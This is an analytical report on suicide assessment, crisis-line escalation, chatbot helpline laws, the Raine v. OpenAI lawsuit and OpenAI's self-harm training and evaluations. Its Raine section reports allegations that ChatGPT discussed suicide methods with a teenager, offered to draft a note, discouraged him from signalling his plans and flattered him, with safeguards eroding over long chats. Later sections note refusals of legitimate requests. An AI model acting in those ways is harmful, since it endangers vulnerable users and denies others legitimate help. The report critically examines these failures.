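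Asking also brings out information that people don't volunteer. *Assessing the Need for Mental Health Support From Free-Text Responses* tested language models that use people's written answers to estimate how much help they need. The shorter set of questions had none about suicide, and models using it especially missed suicidal thinking. Adding an explicit question significantly improved the results. Some of that gain came from the study's design, because the therapists whose ratings served as the standard had rated each person's need for support immediately after assessing suicidality. Even so, a classifier that only reads what a user happens to type is in much the same position as the models given the shorter set, because the user hasn't been asked about suicide.

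The main evidence against asking about suicidal thoughts comes from research on online disclosure. *The Impact of Suicidality-Related Internet Use* followed a large group of young and middle-aged internet users and found that those who had disclosed suicidal thoughts online later had more suicidal thoughts. The study attributes this to disclosing. But participants chose whether to disclose, so it could equally be that people disclose when they are already getting worse. Posting online is also different from answering a trained person who then helps. The finding is therefore a weak reason not to ask, though it is a reason to care about what a chatbot does after a user discloses suicidal thoughts.

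### What happens to callers

*Low-threshold secondary and tertiary suicide prevention measures*, a 2026 review, found nine studies of telephone crisis lines, all of which reported less suicidal distress after the call. This evidence is not conclusive, because several of the studies compared callers' answers before and after the conversation. People tend to call when they feel at their worst, so some would have felt better an hour later without calling.

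Some of the outcome measures are also generous. *The Effectiveness of Crisis Line Services* describes a study of 646 calls to the US veterans' crisis line, which counted a call as favourable if the problem was resolved during the call or the caller got a referral to local care. By that measure, 84% of the calls ended favourably. A caller who never followed up the referral would still count as a success, and California's count of notifications has the same weakness. The review rated the study at high risk of bias.

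Callers don't always tell counsellors about suicidal thoughts. IRMI, a publisher on insurance and risk, summarises research on callers whom crisis centres had considered less at risk. Their distress and hopelessness fell during the calls, and the improvement was still there at a follow-up call. But 11% of them had been struggling with suicidal thoughts, and most of those callers hadn't mentioned it.

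The best evidence on deaths comes from the period after 988 launched in 2022. PolicyLab's *Meeting Adolescents’ Mental Health Needs Through 988 and Crisis Support* (2026) reports that about 4,400 fewer people aged 15 to 34 died by suicide in that period than earlier trends had projected, a reduction of 11%. In the states that used 988 most, the reduction was 18%. Fortune (2026) describes the researchers' other checks, which found smaller reductions among people over 65, who use the lifeline less, and no similar change in England, which had no comparable line. Other differences between states or age groups could still explain part of this, and as PolicyLab notes, it doesn't prove cause, but it is much more persuasive than a mood rating at the end of a call.

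### How often crisis lines send emergency services

The 988 Lifeline says that fewer than 2% of calls involve emergency services and that over half of those dispatches have the caller's consent. The most detailed public figures come from *What Happens When People are Actively Suicidal?* (Drapeau, 2024), a white paper for Vibrant Emotional Health, the nonprofit that administered the lifeline at the time. It covers about 3.1 million calls between mid-2019 and September 2023, from centres that reported such data. Emergency services were dispatched on about 19 of every 1,000 calls, roughly 8 of them without the caller's consent.

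In these figures, callers had agreed to 46% of the dispatches and hadn't agreed to 41%. In the remaining 13%, responders couldn't find the person, and the records don't show whether they had consented. Voluntary dispatches are a majority only if those cases are excluded.

Dispatches are more common among callers at imminent risk than among callers overall. Of the calls that the reporting centres classed as imminent risk, around a quarter led to a voluntary dispatch and another fifth to a quarter led to an involuntary one. Drapeau warns that centres recorded imminent risk and dispatches separately, so these shares are approximate. Dispatch rates also vary between centres. In a 2007 sample, one centre sent emergency services on 0.5% of calls and another on 8.5%. Differences between callers may explain some of that gap, but a person's chance of having police sent probably depended partly on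 which centre answered.

Crisis Text Line's rates are lower. It reported active rescues, its term for calling 911, in 0.82% of conversations in 2020. According to its 2023 report, 3% of conversations involved imminent risk and counsellors de-escalated 69% of those, which leaves just under 1% of all conversations. *Interconnected Issue #1* reports that about a quarter of conversations involve suicidal ideation and fewer than 1% need emergency services.

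### The dispute over unwanted dispatch

Critics object to sending anyone to a caller without the caller's consent. *The Problem With 988* (2024), by Trans Lifeline, a peer-support hotline for trans people, argues that crisis lines in the 988 network have policies that compromise callers' safety, privacy and autonomy, and describes a "pipeline" from hotlines to police and psychiatric intervention. When the 988 Lifeline revised its policy in December 2022, Jess Stohlmann-Rainey, a former crisis line director, told Mad in America that it had dropped the phrase "active rescue" but that "in a functional way, it is not that different".

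Another objection, a practical one, is that fear of dispatch keeps people away or makes them less honest. In a 2023 poll of 5,052 American adults, 41% worried that using 988 would bring the police, and 40% that they would be forced to go to hospital. For *Experiences and Perceptions of Crisis Text Services* (2026), LaForge, Teo and colleagues interviewed 39 young adults in Oregon who had had suicidal thoughts. Some liked texting because they could edit what they disclosed and get support without triggering a police visit. The study used a small convenience sample of mostly LGBTQ+ participants, so it can't show how common this is, but it does show that an escalation rule can lead people to withhold the information the rule relies on.

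The 988 Lifeline says in *Why might the 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline utilize any sort of intervention* (2024) that its main purpose is to prevent suicide, so it has to act when someone has begun an attempt or is about to. It accepts that contact with emergency services can be "traumatic and dangerous" for some people and recommends alternatives wherever possible. CBS News reports that counsellors can't see exactly where a caller is, but in rare situations they can ask a 911 dispatcher to try to locate the call.

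Past calls support the lifeline's use of involuntary dispatch better than its mission statement does. When researchers listened to calls to an earlier US network in 2003 and 2004, they heard 33 suicide attempts in progress. Emergency services went out in six of those cases. Eight callers changed their minds, but in ten cases the counsellor didn't start any rescue. The lifeline wrote its guidelines on imminent risk in response. Anyone proposing to ban involuntary dispatch would have to explain what a counsellor should do for someone who is losing consciousness and can't consent. The critics have a stronger case when nobody has started an attempt, because the counsellor then has to predict what will happen in the next few hours. Drapeau himself quotes a psychiatrist who wrote that the word "imminence" casts "a spell of certitude where none exists".

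### Whether a helpline message leads to contact

The chatbot laws depend on people using the helpline number they are given. No published trial appears to have tested whether an automated helpline message leads people to contact the helpline, so the evidence is indirect.

*Is the 988 Lifeline Actually Working?* (Wise, 2026) reports that fewer than one in five people in crisis use 988. LaForge and colleagues cite surveys in which about 42% of US adults had heard of the line, but only a quarter of young adults were willing to use a crisis line. They suspect that people lack information about what happens after they make contact, particularly about when the police might come.

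The interviews contain evidence for and against prompting people to contact a crisis line. One participant had texted a line because that was what "the instructions on the suicidal ads told me to do", so a prompt can work. Others complained that even human counsellors offered resources too quickly. "It just immediately goes to like, resources," one said, and another compared the exchange to an automated customer-service chatbot. A banner that appears after one sad sentence would probably annoy them too.

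Operators could test this fairly cheaply by showing some users a bare phone number and others a sentence or two saying that callers needn't give their names and that emergency services are rarely involved, then comparing how many tap through to the line. Counting taps wouldn't show how many users went on to have a conversation, but it would come closer than counting banners.

### What a chatbot can take from this

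Asking directly about suicide is the crisis-line practice that transfers best to chatbots. A chatbot could reply to the remark about Friday by asking, kindly and plainly, whether the person is thinking about suicide. It could then use the answer to decide how to respond, and the classifier that prompted the question would be doing something close to triage. If the classifier had flagged the student by mistake, the student would get one slightly odd question and then more help with studying, so an operator could set a low threshold for asking.

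The 988 practice of asking everyone about suicide doesn't transfer to chatbots. The 988 guide justifies the compulsory question on the grounds that the person has contacted a service whose mission is suicide prevention, which isn't true of someone asking a chatbot for a pasta recipe. A chatbot needs some reason to ask, so it will miss people who give no sign of risk, including some who would have said yes.

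Parts of the later conversation could carry over too. A chatbot can go through the elements of a safety plan, ask who the person could be with tonight, and return to the subject before the conversation ends. If it asks, it can also distinguish a wish to be dead from an intention to act. Operators subject to Oregon's clause on clinical best practice will have particular reason to study these steps. However, the studies of asking and of crisis calls all involved human beings, and a caller may feel better because another person stayed on the line. The same words from a chatbot may not have the same effect.

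Of crisis lines' practices, escalation transfers least well to chatbots. A crisis line sends help after a counsellor has talked with the person, tried the alternatives and, ideally, consulted a supervisor, and a supervisor reviews the decision afterwards. An automatic alert based on a classifier's score involves none of these steps, and the prediction studies give little reason to trust the score on its own. A chatbot operator can hire reviewers and copy the rule that they examine every escalation for a less invasive alternative. But it would still have to tell users what answering yes to a risk question might lead to, and some would then change their answers.

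## Flagged messages and changed refusal instructions in Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide on April 11, 2025. He had used ChatGPT for about seven months, at first for homework and later as a confidant. That August his parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco Superior Court, alleging a defective product, a failure to warn, and wrongful death. Neither California's nor New York's chatbot law was in force when he died, so the suit relies on older product and negligence law. It describes in unusual detail a system that allegedly detected suicidal thinking hundreds of times and continued the conversations.

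### What the moderation system allegedly recorded

ChatGPT combines a main model, which writes the replies (GPT-4o in Adam's case), with components that users don't see. One of these is a moderation layer, a separate AI model, according to Ars Technica's *After teen suicide, OpenAI claims it is “helping people when they need it most”*. Raine and Raine's *First Amended Complaint* alleges that this layer scored every message and image for self-harm and flagged 377 messages, 181 of which scored above 50% and 23 above 90%. The flags rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than twenty a week by April.

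More than half of the flagged messages therefore scored 50% or less, which suggests that the threshold for flagging was low. But the threshold hardly matters to the family's argument, because an operator that acted only on scores above 90% would still have had 23 messages to act on.

The family says that OpenAI's systems never stopped a conversation with Adam. They allege that ChatGPT discussed suicide methods with him, offered to help write a note, and, when he wrote that he wanted to leave a sign of his plans so that someone would find it and stop him, urged him not to leave it. The complaint contrasts this with the way ChatGPT refuses to reproduce a copyrighted book, or refused to make Adam an image of a public figure. These examples show that OpenAI could have withheld dangerous answers, but not that it routinely ended conversations on other subjects. In both, ChatGPT declined one request,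 and after refusing the image it offered to help with something else.

On his last night, Adam uploaded a photograph of his preparations, which the moderation layer allegedly scored 0% for self-harm. If it scored the picture by itself, months of earlier messages couldn't have affected the result. GPT-4o's reply, as quoted in the complaint, correctly described what the photograph showed. The main model therefore had the information that the detector missed, and still gave a dangerous answer.

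The complaint presents the scores as OpenAI's own real-time records, but its account of them doesn't explain how the family's lawyers obtained them. If the lawyers ran the transcripts through OpenAI's moderation tool afterwards, the scores show what OpenAI could have detected, not necessarily what its systems flagged at the time. The complaint also cites OpenAI documentation for an accuracy of "up to 99.8%" on self-harm. Accuracy is a poor measure for something rare, because if two conversations in a thousand involved suicidal thoughts, a detector that never flagged anything would be 99.8% accurate.

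Another figure from the complaint has been repeated more widely than the flags. The Office of Assemblymember Buffy Wicks' *Nation’s Strongest Chatbot Protections for Children Advance in California Legislature*, a statement promoting the bills that led to Adam's Law, repeats that the chatbot mentioned suicide 1,275 times, about six times as often as Adam. The complaint counts 213 mentions by him. What the chatbot wrote in those mentions matters much more than their number, because the count mixes helpful replies with harmful ones, as did the count of chatbot mentions that California dropped from SB 243. A chatbot's replies are also often longer than the messages they answer.

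### OpenAI's written instructions from 2022 to 2025

The family argues that OpenAI removed a rule that would have protected Adam. They say that ChatGPT had to refuse any discussion of suicide until May 2024, when OpenAI instructed it to keep users talking instead, and that a revision in February 2025 weakened the safeguards again. OpenAI published its instructions, so outsiders can check most of these claims.

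The oldest document is a set of guidelines dated July 2022, as Fortune (2023) reported. OpenAI used them in fine-tuning, according to a catalogue entry for the *Snapshot of ChatGPT model behavior guidelines*. In May 2024, the company replaced them with the first draft of its *Model Spec* (2024), a public description of how its models should behave. It revised the draft the following February (*Model Spec*, 2025).

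| Version | Requests for harmful content | Users in distress |
|---|---|---|
| July 2022 | Refuse content that "promotes, encourages, or depicts" self-harm | The passage on self-harm content gives no separate instruction |
| May 2024 | "Must not encourage or enable self-harm" | Let users feel heard, encourage them to seek support, give crisis resources, and don't "change or quit the conversation" |
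| February 2025 | The same ban, plus advice to seek immediate help if danger is imminent | Similar support, but "never change or quit the conversation" |

The 2022 rule is narrower than the family says. It applies when a user "requests inappropriate content", and its sample reply is "I can't answer that". It doesn't require the chatbot to end a conversation or refuse every discussion of suicide. A boy who confides that the thought of suicide calms him isn't requesting content that promotes it. But the rule also uses the broad word "depicts", and people preparing training examples may well have applied the refusal to any mention of suicide.

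Both revisions also kept the ban on helping with self-harm. The May 2024 draft made it a rule, which developers and users couldn't override, and illustrated it with a chatbot declining to describe painless methods. The February text gave the ban its own heading and a longer sample refusal that included the 988 number. The version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) dated April 11, the day Adam died, still listed self-harm instructions as an example of the harm a chatbot could cause by obeying a user.

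The family is right that the February list of "disallowed content" doesn't include self-harm, which appears instead under "Take extra care in risky situations". However, the May draft had no list with that name and placed the self-harm rule under a heading about information hazards. The new heading sounds softer, and a hurried reader might have taken it as permission to use judgment, but the sentence beneath it still used the words "must not".

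The instruction to stay in the conversation did change. It appeared in May 2024 as a default and became firmer the following February, when OpenAI added "never". Raine and Raine call the combination of this instruction and the ban an "unresolvable contradiction", because the chatbot had to keep talking about self-harm without reinforcing it, but crisis counsellors do this routinely. The Model Spec also gave the ban the highest level of authority and the advice on supportive conversation a lower one, so the ban should have prevailed in any conflict. A better version of the family's argument is that the model has another chance to fail each time a user returns to the subject, which may happen hundreds of times, and "never quit" removes one way of limiting those chances.

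The complaint also argues that the Model Spec forbade the chatbot to ask what a user intended, which would have left it unable to recognise a suicidal request. The February text contains such a ban, but in a section on illicit behaviour such as bomb-making. The May draft told the chatbot to ask clarifying questions when a request was very unclear.

None of these texts gives engagement as a reason for the change. A note added to OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec* (2024) for the February update lists customizability, transparency and intellectual freedom as the aims. A company wouldn't necessarily publish a commercial motive, so internal documents could still support the family. But the family's own account of the Model Specs has changed. The original *Complaint* (Raine and Raine, 2025) described them as "designed to prevent the very harm that killed Adam Raine". The amended version drops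 those words and blames the Model Spec for his death.

The original wording fits the published text better. In the amended complaint, the family argues that one of ChatGPT's worst replies in April followed the February instructions step by step, by acknowledging Adam's feelings, reassuring him and continuing the conversation. But OpenAI also instructed ChatGPT to avoid "normalizing harmful behavior" and to guide people towards help, so the reply broke the instructions if the family has quoted it fairly.

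It is also unclear how closely these documents match the way OpenAI trained its models. OpenAI wrote in the May draft that it had "not yet used the Model Spec in its current form", although parts drew on earlier training documents. GPT-4o came out five days later. According to OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), its models had been trained since early 2023 to withhold self-harm instructions and respond supportively. If so, ChatGPT had stopped giving flat refusals more than a year before the rule that supposedly ended them. This is the defendant's account, published on the day the family sued, but it is still a reason not to use the documents to date changes in the chatbot's behaviour.

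OpenAI added an instruction to stay in the conversation and made it stricter, but it never withdrew the instruction to refuse to help with self-harm. The claim that OpenAI replaced a rule to refuse with a rule to keep users engaged is therefore about half right.

### OpenAI's answer

OpenAI filed its answer in November 2025. Insurance Journal (2025) reported that the company said ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and that a full reading of the chats showed his death "was not caused by ChatGPT". OpenAI also said Adam had told the chatbot about recurring suicidal thoughts that began years before he used it.

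Both sides agree that ChatGPT sometimes mentioned help. The plaintiffs conceded in their original complaint that it sometimes added "perfunctory crisis resources" before continuing, but they allege in the amended one that it often gave no warning at all. OpenAI's count covers both crisis resources and "trusted individuals", so some of the hundred may have been suggestions to talk to a relative. Even if every one had been a hotline number, the count wouldn't address the allegation about what else the chatbot told him.

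OpenAI also blamed misuse. It argued that Adam's "unforeseeable use" of ChatGPT contributed to any harm, and it pointed to terms of use that prohibited asking for advice about self-harm, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. The claim that this use was unforeseeable is hard to accept, because OpenAI's Model Spec includes a sample conversation with a user who is thinking about killing himself. A prohibition in the terms of use also does little for someone in a crisis. The family's lawyer told PolitiFact that it was disingenuous of OpenAI to shift liability.

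Outsiders can't yet tell which side has quoted the conversations fairly. In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), OpenAI said that it had filed the transcripts under seal and that the complaint used "selective portions" of the chats. In December, OpenAI added that the family wanted to keep only part of the transcripts sealed and that it would follow the court's decision.

According to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), the court coordinated several lawsuits over ChatGPT and mental health, including *Raine*, into a single California proceeding in early 2026. That ruling doesn't decide who was at fault. Tech Justice Law, a legal group that helped bring the original *Raine* complaint, filed three more suits against OpenAI in the same court that October.

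### Why safeguards weaken in long conversations

In its August 2025 post, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards work better in short exchanges and that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as a conversation grows. The company explained that ChatGPT might correctly give a hotline number when someone first mentions suicide, but many messages later give an answer that violates its safeguards.

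The post doesn't explain why this happens. One explanation in the complaint is that OpenAI tested GPT-4o on conversations unlike the ones people had with it. Raine and Raine cite the safety report for GPT-5, a later model. GPT-4o scored 100% on requests for self-harm instructions in single-prompt tests, but 73.5% in tests with several rounds of conversation, failing about one time in four. The tests may also have differed in difficulty, so length might not account for the whole drop. Still, a developer who saw only the single-prompt score would have had no reason to look for the problem.

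Another explanation is that a language model generates each reply from the text before it, so hundreds of warm, agreeable answers make another one more likely. The plaintiffs blame GPT-4o's tendency to flatter and validate users, and its memory feature, which carried personal details from one conversation to another. They quote OpenAI's admission that GPT-4o "skewed toward responses that were overly supportive but disingenuous". A model can also process only a limited amount of text at once, so in a very long exchange it may no longer have access to an early disclosure.

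A classifier on the chatbot's output should catch some of these failures, but OpenAI wrote in the same post that blocking sometimes failed too, usually because the classifier underestimated how severe the content was. The company said it was adjusting its thresholds, and it later updated how the model handles self-harm conversations.

The family calls the long-conversation explanation a distraction from the missing refusal rule, and says ChatGPT sometimes gave no warning even in a first exchange. If the transcripts confirm that, conversation length can't be the whole explanation. But the family's position is a little awkward, because the same complaint uses OpenAI's admission to argue that the company knew about a dangerous defect and hid it.

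### Whether detection and referral would have been enough

If New York's reasonable-efforts law had applied to ChatGPT in early 2025, whether the system made enough referrals would have depended on what counted as a detection. By the family's figures, it flagged 377 messages, 23 of them with scores above 90%. It made about a hundred referrals, too few to answer most of the 377 flags but several times the number that scored above 90%. The operator chooses the threshold, so it could largely comply by defining detection narrowly, as long as its efforts still looked reasonable.

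A system that flagged messages and gave out hotline numbers could therefore have met the minimum duty, and ChatGPT arguably came close. New York's case would probably have depended on the word "addressing".

California's law would have given the family more support for their case, because the replies they allege would count as suicide content even if the term covers only encouraging or assisting suicide. OpenAI could have answered that it maintained a protocol, with trained refusals and a classifier to block dangerous replies. The annual report to the state would have included Adam's referrals only as part of a total.

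A chatbot that replied to a suicidal user with only "I can't answer that", the refusal the family wants restored, would breach both laws because the reply contains no referral. The complaint also cites a more useful proposal from clinicians who wrote to OpenAI in September 2025. They recommended that ChatGPT respond to suicidal thoughts immediately by saying that it isn't human, urging the user to contact someone they trust and giving the 988 number. That response would satisfy the duty to refer, but it doesn't settle what the chatbot should do when the user ignores the message and keeps typing.

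Adam allegedly kept sending messages for months, and neither law requires an operator to treat a user's twentieth flag in a week differently from the first. In August 2025, OpenAI described a team that reviewed conversations in which users planned to harm others. It described no such review for self-harm, and said it didn't refer those cases to the police out of respect for users' privacy. A system that counted each user's flags could have sent Adam's account to a reviewer without involving the police. Nobody outside OpenAI can say how many novelists, nurses and bereaved relatives it would also have sent to review, because the complaint covers one user and gives no error rates.

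### What the case can't show about causation

Even a complete transcript wouldn't show what Adam would have done without ChatGPT, or with a version that refused to discuss suicide. The complaint itself quotes him telling the chatbot that he had been suicidal since about age 11. That supports OpenAI's point about earlier risk, but it doesn't clear the company. A dangerous answer may do the most harm to someone already at risk, and California law generally requires a defendant's conduct to be a substantial factor in the harm, not necessarily the only one.

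The timing is also hard to interpret. According to Raine and Raine, Adam's daily use grew from under an hour in December 2024 to nearly four hours by March. Heavy use may have made him worse, he may have used the chatbot more as he got worse, or both. The family links the rise to the February revision of the Model Spec, but their complaint dates the first discussions of methods to January.

Other deaths don't resolve this. The complaint quotes Altman's estimate that about 1,500 people a week had probably talked about suicide with ChatGPT and "still died". With so many users, some would die after such conversations even if the chatbot had no effect or helped most of the people who confided in it. Finding out which safeguard makes a difference would require comparing similar users who had different safeguards, which a lawsuit about one boy can't do.

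## How OpenAI trained ChatGPT to respond to people in crisis

On October 3, 2025, about five weeks after Adam Raine's parents sued, OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model, GPT-5, with new training on conversations about distress. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes the training, which covered suicide and self-harm, psychosis and mania, and emotional reliance on the chatbot.

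### Defining and grading a good reply

OpenAI began with detailed guides, which it calls taxonomies, that list the signs of a sensitive conversation and describe good and bad replies. It measured how often such conversations occurred, checked its definitions with outside experts, trained the model, changed the product around it and measured again. It also revised the Model Spec to put more emphasis on indirect signs of suicide risk.

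"I just want everything to be over by Friday" is a very indirect sign that someone is in crisis. The taxonomy's writers must decide whether it counts and whether a gentle question is the right reply. Every score OpenAI reports depends on decisions like these, but the announcement only describes the taxonomies and does not include their text.

More than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care doctors helped OpenAI. Some wrote ideal replies to mental health prompts, some rated the safety of replies from different models, and others analysed replies or gave general advice. OpenAI doesn't explain how it used this material in training, though developers normally use written replies and ratings for fine-tuning.

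The announcement includes a sample conversation with a frightened user who believes aircraft are putting thoughts into their head. ChatGPT tells the user plainly that this can't happen, offers ways to calm down, gives the 988 number and asks what feels most frightening. The announcement has no equivalent sample for suicide, but this one suggests that OpenAI was training ChatGPT to continue difficult conversations.

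Psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 replies and often disagreed about which were good. They reached the same verdict, desirable or undesirable, 71% to 77% of the time. That is much better than the 50% expected from coin tosses, but it means a second clinician would have disagreed with the first on about one reply in four. When clinicians disagree, a model trained on their judgments has to follow one side, and users can't tell which.

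### What the October 2025 update changed

OpenAI published several before-and-after figures for suicide and self-harm. The narrower ones are in its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which reports how often the model avoided content that OpenAI's policies prohibit.

| Test | August 2025 model | October 2025 model |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the taxonomy in hard self-harm conversations | 77% | 91% |
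| Avoided disallowed content, "self-harm/intent" | 87.4% | 93.3% |
| Avoided disallowed content, "self-harm/instructions" | 80.5% | 89.0% |

Software graded all three tests. On the first, which used more than 1,000 conversations, the failure rate fell from 23% to 9%. But the updated model still failed 11% of the tests on self-harm instructions (last row), the only kind of content that every version of OpenAI's policy has required it to withhold.

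These rates don't describe ordinary use, because OpenAI chose test conversations that existing models were handling badly. That makes the tests sensitive, but it also makes any new model look slightly better by comparison. A language model's replies vary from one attempt to the next, so some of the earlier failures happened by chance and would have disappeared on a second attempt without any training.

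Clinicians who compared replies to 630 challenging self-harm conversations found 52% fewer undesired answers from the new model than from GPT-4o, the model Adam Raine had used. OpenAI also estimates that the rate of replies falling short of its taxonomy in real traffic dropped by 65%. It doesn't give a starting rate for either figure. The results suggest that the model's replies probably did improve, although OpenAI wrote the standard, chose the cases and built the automated grader.

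### Scores for later models

OpenAI already ran self-harm tests before releasing a model, and with GPT-5.1 it added its tests for psychosis, mania and emotional reliance to the standard checks. Self-harm scores have gone up and down since then. For models that reason at length before answering, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports scores of 92.6% for GPT-5.1, 96.1% for GPT-5.2, 98.7% for GPT-5.4, 91.7% for GPT-5.5 and 94.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol, which was released in July 2026. The company warns that only scores from the same table are comparable because it keeps changing its tests and graders, so these scores can't be compared with the October 2025 figures.

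OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a report on that August's ChatGPT update, covers the quicker models that handle most everyday chats. It includes two kinds of self-harm test. The fixed test uses a prewritten conversation, and the grader checks only the model's last reply. In the simulated test, software plays a difficult user who responds to what the model writes, and the grader checks every reply from the model.

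| Model | Fixed conversations | Simulated conversations |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 84.6% | 81.6% |
| GPT-5.5 Instant | 84.4% | 83.9% |
| GPT-5.5 Instant, May 2026 update | 87.5% | 85.2% |
| GPT-5.5 Instant, June 2026 update | 93.7% | 96.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, August 2026 | 93.4% | 90.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, August 2026 | 93.2% | 91.1% |

On the fixed test, the August models look as safe as the one they replaced. On the simulated test, the share of replies that broke OpenAI's policy rose from 3.3% for the June model to 9.9% for Sol. At that rate, Sol would break the policy about twice, on average, in a simulated conversation with twenty replies. This increase is more worrying than one on the fixed test would be, because ChatGPT's safeguards had failed before in long conversations.

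OpenAI acknowledges that Sol's drop is statistically significant. It released the model anyway because experiments with real users showed no increase in undesirable replies, and it promised to investigate the mismatch. Real conversations are much easier to handle than the simulated ones, so both results could be right. But OpenAI estimates that only 0.05% of messages contain signs of suicidal thinking or intent. An experiment covering a million messages would include about 500 such messages, too few to detect a small rise in rare failures. OpenAI doesn't say how large its experiments were.

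The tests also leave out the classifiers and other safeguards used in the product, so users may see fewer failures than the tests found. The results for Luna still matter a great deal because OpenAI made it the default model for free users.

The July system card contains a rare estimate of failures in normal use. OpenAI took past ChatGPT conversations from users who let it use their data, had GPT-5.6 Sol write a new final reply to each, and labelled the replies automatically. It forecast that disallowed replies about mental health would fall from 0.03% to 0.02% of replies. That category covers psychosis and mania, not suicide. The fall may also be due to chance, because OpenAI used a lenient significance test and didn't correct for the number of categories it compared. The method is more useful than the result because it could give outsiders a failure rate for ordinary conversations about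 self-harm.

In September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, then its most capable public model. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on simulated self-harm conversations and on the self-harm test for users under 18. It also did better on conversations in which no single message reveals the danger. OpenAI ran these conversations both with and without "safety context", a safeguard that combines warning signs from separate conversations.

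A model can raise its safety scores by refusing more, so OpenAI also measured how helpfully Astra handled legitimate requests. Astra refused fewer harmless requests and added fewer judgmental caveats. The cheaper models that followed three weeks later, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, performed about the same as their predecessors on the simulated mental health and self-harm tests, so the best crisis training doesn't automatically reach everyone who uses ChatGPT. OpenAI notes that Luna's resistance to manipulation may partly reflect a tendency to refuse legitimate requests.

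### How safe completions change the reward

OpenAI changed what it rewards in training before any of these updates. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025), whose authors all worked at OpenAI, describes the method the company used for GPT-5. Earlier models had learned to either answer or refuse a request, judging mainly by the user's apparent intent. The paper shows how fragile this was with two versions of a question about setting off a firework compound from a distance. Both asked for the same technical details, but OpenAI's o3 model refused the one that was worded a little more suspiciously and answered the other in full.

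The new training has two stages. In the first, a model receives each prompt with the relevant safety policy and reasons about what the policy allows. It can answer directly, give only general, safe guidance, or decline with an explanation and alternatives. A second model discards unsafe examples. OpenAI then fine-tunes the model on the remaining examples with the policy text removed from the prompt, so that the model learns to apply the policy without seeing it.

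The second stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model generates replies and training makes high-scoring ones more likely. Each reply gets a safety score *s* and a helpfulness score *h*, both between 0 and 1, and the reward *r* is their product:

*r* = *h* × *s*

A severe violation of the policy has a safety score of 0, so it earns nothing however helpful it is. A borderline reply gets something in between. Helpfulness can be direct, meaning that the reply does what the user asked, or indirect, meaning that it supports the user's "underlying well-being and goals" in some other way. Suppose a user in despair asks for a suicide method. With invented scores, the rewards might be:

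| Reply | *s* | *h* | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provides the method | 0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| "I can't answer that" | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Withholds the method, asks whether the user is safe tonight, offers 988 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

A reward for refusing correctly would score the last two replies equally, since both withhold the method, but here the last one scores seven times as high. That is a strong reason to prefer this reward for crisis conversations, where the stock refusal in OpenAI's 2022 guidelines would leave someone to face the problem alone.

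Multiplying the scores can favor a slightly unsafe reply. A very helpful reply with a slightly unsafe detail might score 1.0 for helpfulness and 0.8 for safety, giving it a reward of 0.8, which is higher than the supportive reply's reward in the table. A developer who used this reward to train responses about self-harm would need a policy that gives even partial information about methods a safety score close to zero.

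Yuan and colleagues tested the method by training two versions of a small model that differed only in their safety training. On about 9,000 prompts from real ChatGPT use, the safe-completion version was safer when the user's intent was unclear and about as safe otherwise. Its safe replies to malicious prompts scored over a point higher for helpfulness on a four-point scale. They also found GPT-5 safer than o3 by 9 percentage points on ambiguous prompts and 10 on malicious ones, but those models differed in many other ways.

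People who hadn't seen OpenAI's policy then compared the two models' replies to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour. They rated 90% of the safe-completion model's replies as safe, against 87% for the refusal-trained model. They found the safe-completion reply more helpful 53% of the time and the refusal-trained model's reply more helpful 30% of the time. The safe-completion model's unsafe replies also tended to be milder, with a third fewer in the most unsafe category.

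None of the prompts concerned self-harm. They covered illicit behaviour, erotic content, hate speech and private data, so the results can't show how well the method works for someone who is suicidal. Under the study's policy, the model should politely refuse and disengage when a user states a clear intent to do harm, such as blowing up a building. Applying that rule to someone who states a clear intent to die would be harmful, because that person needs the model to stay engaged.

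OpenAI has nonetheless extended the approach to warning signs that build up during a conversation, writing in May 2026 that this training "builds on our safe completion approach". When the default model at the time was also given notes about earlier conversations, its safe replies in suicide and self-harm tests improved by 39%. OpenAI checked whether the notes made ordinary replies worse, and found that users had no meaningful preference between replies with and without them. The check was sensible, but it wouldn't detect harm to the few people whose notes were wrong.

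### Switching to another model

OpenAI can change a model's replies through training, and ChatGPT can also pass a message to a different model. OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025), published on September 2, announced a plan to send sensitive conversations to models that reason before they answer. The company was testing this by the end of the month. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said in a statement reproduced by Willison (2025) that the switch happens "on a per-message basis" and is temporary. ChatGPT tells users which model is active if they ask.

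Turley was responding to strong reactions from GPT-4o users who had noticed the change. For them, a false positive meant that a model they hadn't chosen answered their message. The harm is mild, since they still got an answer, but it may feel strange to tell a familiar chatbot something painful and get a reply in another voice. Because the switching happens message by message, it also matters how much of the conversation the router uses, which Turley's statement doesn't make clear. If the router used only the latest message, a user who disclosed suicidal thoughts and then asked an innocent-sounding question could end up back with the default model.

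### Parents, trusted contacts and the police

ChatGPT's escalation steps involve people outside the conversation. Parents who link their account to their teenager's don't normally see the teenager's conversations. But OpenAI (2025) states that it "may" notify them in rare cases when its system and trained reviewers detect possible signs of serious self-harm, so it doesn't commit to doing so every time.

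Trusted Contact, the voluntary version for adults, extended this system in May 2026. A user can name one adult, who has a week to accept the invitation. If the system flags a serious concern, ChatGPT encourages the user to contact that person directly and suggests ways to start the conversation. The reviewers then decide whether to send the person an alert, which links to expert advice on talking to someone in distress. Either person can end the arrangement at any time.

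OpenAI admits that a notification "may not always reflect exactly what someone is experiencing". Human review should catch many mistakes, but reviewers can't ask the user what they meant, as crisis line counsellors can. The feature also can't help someone who never set it up, and people with nobody to nominate may be among those who most need human support.

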